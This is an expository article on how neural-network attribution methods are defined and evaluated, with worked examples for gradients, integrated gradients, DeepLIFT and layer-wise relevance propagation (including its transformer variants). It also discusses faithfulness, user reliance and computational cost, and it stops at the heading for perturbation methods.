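# Evaluating attribution methods that explain neural network decisions to users

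## What an attribution is and what it means for one to be good

Attribution methods explain single decisions of a neural network, such as labeling a phone app "malicious". They give each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the decision. The parts can be pixels in an image, words in a text or the permissions an app requests. The methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the output of opaque models understandable to people. Researchers have proposed dozens of them over roughly the past decade. Developers use the scores to look for faults in a model. Doctors, fraud reviewers and security analysts may see these scores next to the model's output, as a reason to accept or reject it.

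The scores may not match what the network computed, and even if they match it well, they may not help the person reading them.

### One number per feature

A trained network is a function that turns a list of numbers into a score. These numbers, called input features, might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or a 1 or 0 for whether an app requests each permission. A network that chooses among several labels produces a score for each and picks the label with the highest score. It computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, using constants called weights that are set during training. There can be millions of weights, so nobody can tell why the network made a decision just by reading them.

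*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual formal definition. An attribution for a network F at an input x is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), one per feature, where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output F(x). The definition also requires a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of the features, because attributing an outcome to a cause implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. The baseline is often a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for other data. A positive number means that the feature raised the output from its baseline level, and a negative number means that it lowered the output. For images, software usually draws the numbers as a heatmap, which researchers call an attribution map or saliency map.

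The simplest case is a linear function, such as f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂. At the input (3, 4) the output is 2, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. Moving the first feature from 0 to 3 adds 6 to the output, and moving the second from 0 to 4 subtracts 4, in each case regardless of the other feature's value. The attributions are therefore 6 and −4. They add up to 2, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

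The attribution is no longer unique when a feature's effect depends on its own level or on the other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the example of the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). The output is 1, but it would be 0 if either feature were 0. With the baseline (0, 0), two well-known methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, give each feature ½. If only the baseline changes, to (1, 0), integrated gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second differs between baseline and input.

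Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients raises both features from zero in proportion, so x₁ is the smaller throughout and receives the whole 1. Shapley values are computed by changing the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders. Whichever feature changes second causes the whole rise, so each receives ½. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one "somewhat subjective".

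Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether five methods meet a natural requirement that, for any group of features, the attributions add up to the fall in output when those features are set to zero. They proved that the methods meet this requirement for groups of every size only where the model behaves linearly, and that all five then give identical attributions. One number per feature cannot record how features act together. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) reaches a related result by treating eight methods as ways of fitting a simple function to the network near one input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. No method is best for every neighbourhood, though the choice of neighbourhood would not matter if the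 network were linear.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

If several answers are defensible, correctness is not a sufficient standard for an attribution. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, which in practice means how well it matches what they would consider important. A third standard, usefulness, is how much an attribution improves a person's performance on a task, such as predicting the model's output or deciding a case.

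Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system whose explanations are plausible and useful but unfaithful. Its heatmaps highlight random content words in a text when the model's output is correct, and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The heatmaps over content words look sensible but have no connection with the model's computation. They are still useful, because people will make better decisions if they accept the outputs that come with sensible-looking heatmaps. The case is extreme, since the system would have to detect the model's errors, but any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs will have some of the same effect. The danger is that someone will mistake the heatmap for the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it.

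An attribution can also be faithful but useless to its reader. Ancona and colleagues describe a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. With $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000. These figures are exact, and they show where the capital came from. But an investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the multipliers, which favour the second investment by almost ten to one. The contributions would mislead that investor because they favour the first.

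The usefulness of an explanation depends on the decision it informs. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines this formally. In one example, a physician must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, while not ordering one scores a fixed amount ε between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the physician should order one when p is greater than ε. An explanation is valuable to the extent that it raises the expected score. The definition distinguishes the largest gain anyone could get from the explanation from the gain people actually show when they receive it.

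Under their framework, attribution scores would teach nothing to an ideally rational physician who already has the input and the model's output and knows how they relate to the disease, because a program computes the scores from those two alone. Any benefit must come from real physicians not extracting everything from the data in front of them. That is a reasonable assumption, but it makes the scores' usefulness depend on the people who read them, so studying the network cannot show whether the scores are useful.

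People also cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one, so people's judgements measure plausibility. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Unifying VXAI* with heatmaps for a photograph that a network labels "bird". If the bright region seems wrong, the network may have relied on the wrong part of the picture, or the network may be sound and the attribution method may have failed. A sensible heatmap is not conclusive either, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty network. It makes sense to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any summary of a large network in one number per feature loses information. The practical question is whether the summary keeps enough for its purpose.

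### Trust and reliance

Many researchers hope that explanations will make people trust AI systems. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that the field has used "trust" for two different things. One is trust itself, an attitude that people report in questionnaires. The other is reliance, the behaviour of following the system's advice. Researchers can observe reliance directly, for instance by recording how far a person moves an initial price estimate towards the system's recommendation.

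Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also matter. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Even people's own reports of how much they rely on a system correlated only moderately with following its advice (r = 0.425) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Questionnaires nevertheless remain the most common instrument, according to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023).

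Trusting a system more can lead to worse decisions, because systems make mistakes. Suppose a detector classifies 100 security alerts as real attacks or false alarms and gets 80 right. An analyst follows it on 75 of those 80 and on 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. The analyst then decides 90 alerts correctly, 75 by following the detector and 15 by overruling it. If an added explanation persuades the analyst to follow the detector every time, agreement rises from 80 to 100 per cent and trust presumably rises too, but the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 80.

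The better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Neither a trust score nor a rate of agreement can distinguish these, so researchers need to know, for each case, whether the advice was correct and what the person did with it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that if explanations produce blind trust, it is naive to believe that the human in the loop is overseeing anything.

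### Who receives explanations

*TED* (2018), a paper on teaching AI systems to explain their decisions, distinguishes several audiences. Developers want to know whether the model works as intended and what to fix, and they can handle technical detail. Expert decision-makers, such as physicians and loan officers, must decide whether to accept a recommendation in a particular case. They need explanations in the terms of their own field and have little patience for complicated ones. People affected by a decision, such as patients and loan applicants, want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Regulators and auditors also ask for explanations, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formal documentation they require may conflict with the simplicity that end users want.

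These audiences ask different kinds of question, and an attribution answers only some of them. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of questions users might ask an AI system and used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) later paired the questions with techniques for answering them. Feature scores answer "why?". The question "how to be that?", meaning what it would take to get another outcome, calls for a counterfactual, which is a changed input that would lead the model to a different decision.

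*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates two aims that someone refused a loan may have. An applicant who wants recourse accepts the decision as correct and looks for a way to reverse it, such as paying off other debts. The other aim is to contest the decision as mistaken or unfair, for example because it depended on the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. A large attribution for the neighbourhood, if faithful, would be good grounds for a complaint, but the only practical recourse would be to move house. A large attribution for existing debt suggests reducing that debt, though, as with the two investments, the size of a contribution does not show how much a change would achieve. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who learns only that she has too little credit history and too much debt for her income. This satisfies the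 requirement to explain but may still leave her unable to challenge the refusal.

### Kinds of evidence

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) sorts evaluations into three families. Mathematical metrics score an attribution without human participants. Objective user measures record what people can do with an explanation, such as estimating how often a classifier is right. Subjective user measures record what people report, typically their trust and satisfaction. The choice of family matters because, in an experiment with 166 participants, which of three kinds of map came out best depended on the family used. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) instead divides evaluations by setting: real tasks with the people who do them, simplified tasks with lay people, or no people.

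Proof gives the firmest but narrowest results. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. They proved that the gradient, the slope of the output at one input, is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative if the function's steepness and curvature are limited. No experiment could establish this for every such function. However, a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and it can't establish whether a given network meets them.

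Automated tests can be run on actual networks and can cover thousands of cases with little effort. A typical test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, a sign of how little agreement there is. Each metric is a proxy for faithfulness or some other property, and it can fail to track that property. For example, an image with pixels missing may be an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may fall merely because the image is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

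Experiments with people can show whether an explanation changes what they understand or decide. In a common design called forward simulation, participants predict what the model will output on a new input, whether or not that output is correct. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of the task, participants see the explanation while they predict. In other experiments, participants decide cases themselves, with and without explanations. Random assignment lets researchers credit a difference in results to the explanation. A placebo explanation, which looks similar but is random or irrelevant, helps them check that the content made the difference. Success in such an experiment is evidence that the explanation is useful for that task and those participants, but only weak evidence that it is faithful, as the punctuation example illustrates. Results from lay people on a simplified task also may not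 carry over to experts.

Workplace studies come closest to testing whether the system serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider an experiment on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, strong evidence of success, but costly and hard to do well. Much workplace research is looser and relies on interviews and observation. It can show whether analysts open the explanation at all, what they compare it with and when they ignore it. It can seldom isolate the explanation's effect on the quality of decisions, because the correct answer may never be known and because time pressure, other tools and colleagues' opinions change at the same time.

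## Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) compute attributions by working backward from a network's output to its input. Gradient methods base attributions on how fast the output changes as each input feature changes. LRP divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network one layer at a time. Both need access to the network's weights.

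A small network is enough to show how the methods differ. It has two input features and two hidden units, which are intermediate values between input and output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the features and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. The output F is the sum of the two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

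F = h₁ + h₂

At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 1, h₂ is 4 and F is 5.

### Slopes and contributions

The plain gradient scores each feature by ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone changes slightly. Software computes the slopes for all features in one backward pass, multiplying the slopes of successive layers from the output back to the input. In the example, raising x₁ a little raises each hidden unit by the same amount, so its slope is 2. Raising x₂ a little lowers h₁ by the same amount and raises h₂ by twice as much, so its slope is 1 and the gradient is (2, 1).

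These numbers measure sensitivity, like the multipliers in the investment example, and they do not add up to the output. In *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) squared the gradients of a network that recognises handwritten digits and drew them as heatmaps. The maps were scattered and did not focus on the strokes of the digit. Such a map shows which pixels would make the image more or less of a "3" if they changed, rather than what makes it a "3" now.

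Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. A feature scores highly if it is present in the input and the output is sensitive to it. In the example, the scores are (4, 1), which add up to the output of 5. The scores always add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases, the constants that many networks add to their weighted sums. This is because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. With biases, the scores may not add up to the output.

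Gradient times input can assign too much negative relevance. In the digit network, 38 per cent of the total relevance was negative, far more than the share of pixels that were evidence against the digit. Montavon and colleagues say this happens because the method implicitly compares the actual image with an all-zero image, which is too different from it.

Slopes are also noisy in deep networks, where they can differ sharply between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by adding random noise to the input N times and averaging the gradients:

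SmoothGradᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + noiseₖ)

The result is meant to show the network's typical sensitivity around the input. The user has to choose N and the amount of noise. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that in ordinary use nobody knows the right explanation to tune these settings against.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

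All of these methods fail when the output has levelled off. Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

with the baseline (0, 0). Its output is 0 at the baseline, rises as the features increase, and stays at 1 once they add up to 1 or more. It behaves like an alarm that is already at full volume. At (2, 1) the output is 1, and the features are plainly responsible for it. But a small change in either feature has no effect, so the gradient is (0, 0) and so is gradient times input. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each feature, only about 0.2 per cent of the noisy copies fall where the function has any slope.

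Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, looks at the whole route from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. For the saturating function, the line passes through the points (2t, t). The features add up to 3t, so the gradient is (1, 1) until t reaches ⅓ and (0, 0) after that, which makes the average (⅓, ⅓). Multiplying by the changes of 2 and 1 gives (⅔, ⅓), which adds up to the rise in output, as completeness requires. In the first network, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere on the line from (0, 0), so integrated gradients gives (4, 1), the same as gradient times input.

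A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent. The paper also describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. The choice matters because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network relied on its being black.

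DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) also compares the input with a baseline, but without the many steps of integrated gradients. It records the value of every unit at both inputs and divides each change among the changes that caused it. In the saturating function, the sum inside the ReLU falls by 3, from 1 to −2, with x₁ accounting for 2 of the fall and x₂ for 1. The output rises by 1, so DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, as integrated gradients does. The two methods can differ on other functions. Integrated gradients gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, a property called implementation invariance. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that DeepLIFT and LRP were not designed to have this property.

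### Two methods for image networks

Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM both come from work on convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass at each ReLU. An ordinary gradient passes through a ReLU if the unit was active, but Guided Backpropagation also sets negative gradients to 0. This is meant to show the image details that activate units that raise the output. In the first worked network, both hidden units are active and both raise the output, so the result is again (2, 1). If the output were h₂ − h₁ instead, the true gradient would be (0, 3), but Guided Backpropagation would block the negative signal to h₁ and return (1, 2). Montavon and colleagues add that the values cannot be read directly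 as relevance scores, because they do not add up to the output. The maps look sharp, but the method is among those that fail tests in which researchers randomise the network's weights.

Grad-CAM works with a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. It first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight cₖ, the average of ∂F/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the map. It then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

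Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ cₖAᵏ)

The method then stretches the result to the size of the image. Bright regions are those where filters that raise the chosen label's score responded. The maps are smooth but coarse. With a layer of 14 by 14 positions and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each position covers 16 by 16 pixels. The final ReLU also hides regions that counted against the label, and the scores do not satisfy completeness.

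### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from a conservation rule. The output begins with relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, without creating or losing any, so that every layer has the same total:

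F(x) = Σ relevance in the last hidden layer = … = Σ relevance of the input features

Many explanations can satisfy conservation, and some of them are misleading. Bach and colleagues give an example in which a linear classifier's output is divided among the features in proportion to the absolute size of their terms. For the earlier function 2x₁ − x₂ at (3, 4), the terms are 6 and −4 and the output is 2, so the features would receive 1.2 and 0.8. These add up to 2, but they wrongly suggest that the second feature raised the output. LRP is therefore a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and the user must choose a rule for dividing relevance at each layer.

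The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each lower unit contributed. Let aⱼ be the value of unit j in the lower layer, wⱼₖ the weight on its connection to unit k above, and zₖ the sum that unit k received, including its bias. Then

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ

In the worked network, h₁ contributes 1 and h₂ contributes 4 to the output of 5, so these are their relevances. The sum inside h₁ is 2 − 1, so h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The sum inside h₂ is 2 + 2, so h₂ passes 2 to each feature. The total relevance is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

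This is the same answer as gradient times input, and the two methods agree in every ReLU network. An active ReLU unit outputs the sum it received. If its relevance equals its value times the slope of F with respect to it, then zₖ cancels out of the rule, and each lower unit also receives its value times its slope. The output's relevance has this form, with a slope of 1, so the relevance of every unit down to the features does too. The basic rule is therefore affected by the noise of gradients in deep networks.

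Layer-wise relevance propagation also has the saturation problem. At (2, 1), the output of the saturating function is the constant 1 minus a hidden unit whose value is 0. The constant is a bias and receives all the relevance, leaving (0, 0) for the features. Total relevance is conserved, since the bias counts as a recipient, but the explanation is empty. More generally, each unit's bias bₖ receives a fraction bₖ/zₖ of the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues allow users to redistribute this share among the unit's inputs.

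The other common rules change how units treat small sums and negative contributions.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

This prevents very large scores when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 100 and −99, the basic rule passes on those same amounts. With ε = 1, it passes on 50 and −49.5. The constant absorbs some of the relevance, and it takes a larger share from units whose sums are small. In the worked network, using ε = 1 at the hidden units removes half of h₁'s relevance but only a fifth of h₂'s. The features receive (2.6, 1.1), a total of 3.7.

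The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ become 4 and −1 instead of 2 and −1, so the features receive 4/3 and −1/3 of its relevance. The contributions to h₂ are both positive and remain equal, so the features receive about (3.33, 1.67) in total.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. If pⱼₖ and nⱼₖ are the positive and negative parts of aⱼwⱼₖ, and Pₖ and Nₖ are their totals at unit k, the rule is

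Rⱼ = Σₖ (α · pⱼₖ/Pₖ − β · nⱼₖ/Nₖ) Rₖ, with α − β = 1

The 2015 paper writes the same rule with a plus sign and requires α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions. Then h₁ passes its relevance of 1 to x₁, while h₂ still passes 2 to each feature, and the result is (3, 2). Larger values of α and β restore negative relevance. At h₁, α = 2 and β = 1 would give 2 and −1, and α = 3 and β = 2 would give 3 and −2. A unit with no negative contributions, such as h₂, has no β term to offset α, so any α above 1 makes it pass down more relevance than it received.

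| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (same as gradient times input) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 at the hidden units | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The choice of rule changes the explanation, even for the same network, input and output. The basic rule attributes a fifth of the output to x₂, while the positive-only rule attributes two fifths. The rules differ in how they treat x₂'s negative effect on h₁. The basic rule subtracts this effect from x₂'s share and adds it to x₁'s, whereas the positive-only rule leaves it out. Removing features does not settle which rule is right, because setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output by 1, matching the basic rule, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by 3, matching the positive-only rule.

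### The link to Taylor expansion

A mathematical justification for some of these rules came after the rules themselves. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear formula around a reference point x̃:

F(x) ≈ F(x̃) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x̃)

If x̃ is a root, meaning that F(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the output among the features. A good root, which should be close to the input and resemble real data, is difficult to find for a whole deep network. Even with such a root, one linear formula may describe the network poorly.

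Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this by expanding one unit at a time. A single active ReLU unit is linear, so the formula is exact, and the basic, epsilon and gamma rules each correspond to a choice of reference point. The alpha-beta rule does so only with α = 1 and β = 0. For example, the unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at (2, 1). With the root (0, 0), the terms are 2 and −1, as under the basic rule. The positive-only rule lowers only the features that excite the unit until it switches off at (1, 1). This changes x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ the same, so the terms are 1 and 0. The gamma rule with γ = 1 uses the root (⅔, ⅔), which is farther from the input than (1, 1) but closer than (0, 0). The epsilon rule with ε = 1 uses the reference point (1, ½), where the unit still outputs ½, and the rule absorbs that remainder.

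The correspondence explains why the gamma and positive-only rules tend to be steadier. They compare the input with a nearby point rather than with zero. The correspondence does not prove that their scores are the true contributions. The derivation carries the expansion from one layer to the next by assuming that each unit's relevance is its value times a roughly constant factor, which Montavon and colleagues justify with an approximate argument. The root is also a choice, even when it looks sensible, much like the baseline in integrated gradients.

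### Different rules for different layers

Users often combine several rules in one network. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend keeping the basic rule for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network. The epsilon rule suits the fully connected layers near the top because it suppresses weak and contradictory contributions. Convolutional layers further down are stacked so deeply that the separate effect of each pixel is hard to identify. For these layers they favour the gamma or alpha-beta rule, which give more weight to positive contributions and so spread relevance over groups of pixels.

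The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, while the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs. One such rule accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* mixed rules in networks for tissue images, applying the epsilon rule with ε = 1 to the classification layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers.

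The best settings also vary from one network to another. In the digit network of Montavon and colleagues, α = 2 produced 5 per cent negative relevance, in places that made sense, such as the broken upper loop of an 8. With α = 3, the share rose to 30 per cent and its placement seemed random. On CaffeNet, a larger image network, α = 2 also worked well, but α = 1 was more stable on the very deep GoogLeNet.

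They advise starting with the rules derived from deep Taylor decomposition, switching to α = 2 if the heatmaps are too diffuse, and trying a wider range of rules if the results are still unsatisfactory. A measure of heatmap quality is then used to choose among the rules, which is reasonable if the measure reflects how faithful the heatmaps are to the network's computation. If users judge by eye instead, they will pick the rule whose heatmaps look most plausible, even if another rule is more faithful.

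There is some evidence that LRP improves on gradient times input. Samek and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, tested both on a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes. For questions about whether objects have the same shape, the word most often among the three most relevant was "shape" under LRP and "object" under gradient times input. This is better evidence than an attractive heatmap, because the network answered 93.3 per cent of test questions correctly and could hardly have done so without using the word that identifies the question. For individual questions, however, they found neither method's highlighted text clearly better, and they judged LRP's image maps better by eye.

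### Extending LRP to transformers

The rules above are for layers that compute weighted sums and then apply a simple function to each sum. Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, also contain attention and normalisation layers. They split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of them lists of numbers. It compares the queries with the keys to obtain scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is a weighted average of the values:

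A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, A holds the attention weights, and O holds the outputs. Normalisation layers divide each token's numbers by a measure of their size or spread.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Normalisation causes a problem similar to saturation. Doubling all the inputs to the layer leaves its output almost unchanged, because the layer divides by a quantity that also doubles. The gradient-times-input scores therefore sum to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance is lost. To fix this, the paper treats the divisor as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the layer linear.

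Attention is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Researchers had already faced this problem in LSTMs, an earlier design for text, which multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it passes. They tried giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, and splitting it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly worked best on standard LSTMs, and a study of security models later used the same rule.

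*XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights as constants and propagates all relevance through the values, a method known as CP-LRP. The resulting scores show how much each token contributed to the output, given those weights. They cannot explain why the network attended to particular tokens, because no relevance reaches the queries and keys.

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, propagates relevance through the weights as well. It needs two further rules. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. For the softmax, with input scores sᵢ, output weights pᵢ and incoming relevances Rᵢ, the rule is

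new Rᵢ = sᵢ (Rᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

This rule is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. It does not conserve relevance among the scores. For example, if all scores are 0, the softmax still produces equal positive weights, but the rule assigns the scores no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by treating the equal weights as a hidden bias, since no score causes them.

Transformers use positional encodings to represent each token's position in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods assigned no relevance to these encodings, which also violates conservation.

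### Which transformer rule is better

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether to hold attention constant. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens or image patches in order of relevance and measured how much faster the output fell when the most relevant went first. For the language model LLaMA 2-7b predicting the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85, integrated gradients 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. For an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP 2.53. Replacing CP-LRP's epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised its score to 6.06, so almost all of AttnLRP's advantage on images came from the rule for ordinary linear layers.

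*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a different standard, the change in output when a single token is removed. On two sets of reviews classified by the language model BERT, CP-LRP matched this standard better than AttnLRP. Holding attention constant, as CP-LRP does, helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones.

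They also proved that AttnLRP's rule for products lacks implementation invariance. For example, a network can compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first. The rule then gives 12 of the 24 units of relevance to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which receive 6 each, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Both networks compute the same function, and setting any one factor to 0 lowers the output by 24, so the function's behaviour cannot justify the difference in scores.

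Arras and colleagues tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was for 88 per cent of sentences with AttnLRP, 69 per cent with LRP with constant attention, 37 per cent with gradient times input and 24 per cent with random scores. On GPT-2 small, LRP with constant attention did better than AttnLRP, at 74 per cent against 71. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed between model families. The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb used the subject to do so, which is likely but not certain.

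*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both gradients and the alpha-beta rule from a two-player game on the network, and uses this to design variants of the rule. For an image transformer, it favours holding attention constant. The method's localisation score, which measures how well attributions fall on the right object, dropped from 0.711 to 0.624 when it sent ordinary gradients through the attention layers.

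These results do not show that any one rule is best for transformers. The tests measure different properties, and the ranking of rules changes from model to model even within one test. A rule's success on one model therefore gives users only weak grounds for trusting it on another.

Even with a suitable rule, LRP scores may not explain why a token mattered. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to transformers that identify cell types from gene activity. The most relevant genes matched known markers of the cell types much better than the most active genes did. But some of the models receive the genes in order of activity, and relevance was concentrated at the start of the list. The scores could not show whether those genes mattered because they were informative or because of their position.

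### What each method costs

A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass sends gradients or relevance back to the input. The table lists how many passes are needed to explain one output for one input.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1, ending at the chosen layer |
| SmoothGrad | 1 per noisy copy | 1 per noisy copy |
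| Integrated gradients | about 20 to 300 | about 20 to 300 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 (input and baseline) | 1 |
| LRP, including CP-LRP and AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |

LRP therefore takes about as much computation as a gradient, and Samek and colleagues report that it can produce hundreds of explanations per second on graphics processors. Methods that remove tokens one at a time need a forward pass for each token, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. They use less memory, though, because they don't need a backward pass, which requires the values of all the hidden units. Achtibat and colleagues reduce the memory that AttnLRP needs by storing only some of these values and recomputing the rest, which requires a second forward pass.

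Until recently LRP also took more programming than gradient methods, because specialised software had to replace the backward computation of every type of layer. Arras and colleagues proved that for transformers a modified form of gradient times input gives the same scores as LRP. Their program marks certain quantities, such as the divisors in normalisation layers, as constants, and standard software then computes the gradients. It ran AttnLRP between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original program. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) takes a more general approach, applying LRP rules to the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients.

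One backward pass gives the relevance of every feature and hidden unit, but not how much relevance each unit passed to each unit below it. Computing these flows naively would take a separate backward pass for every hidden unit. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses these flows to trace the failures of language models, makes this manageable by processing many units in each pass.

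## Perturbation methods such as occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

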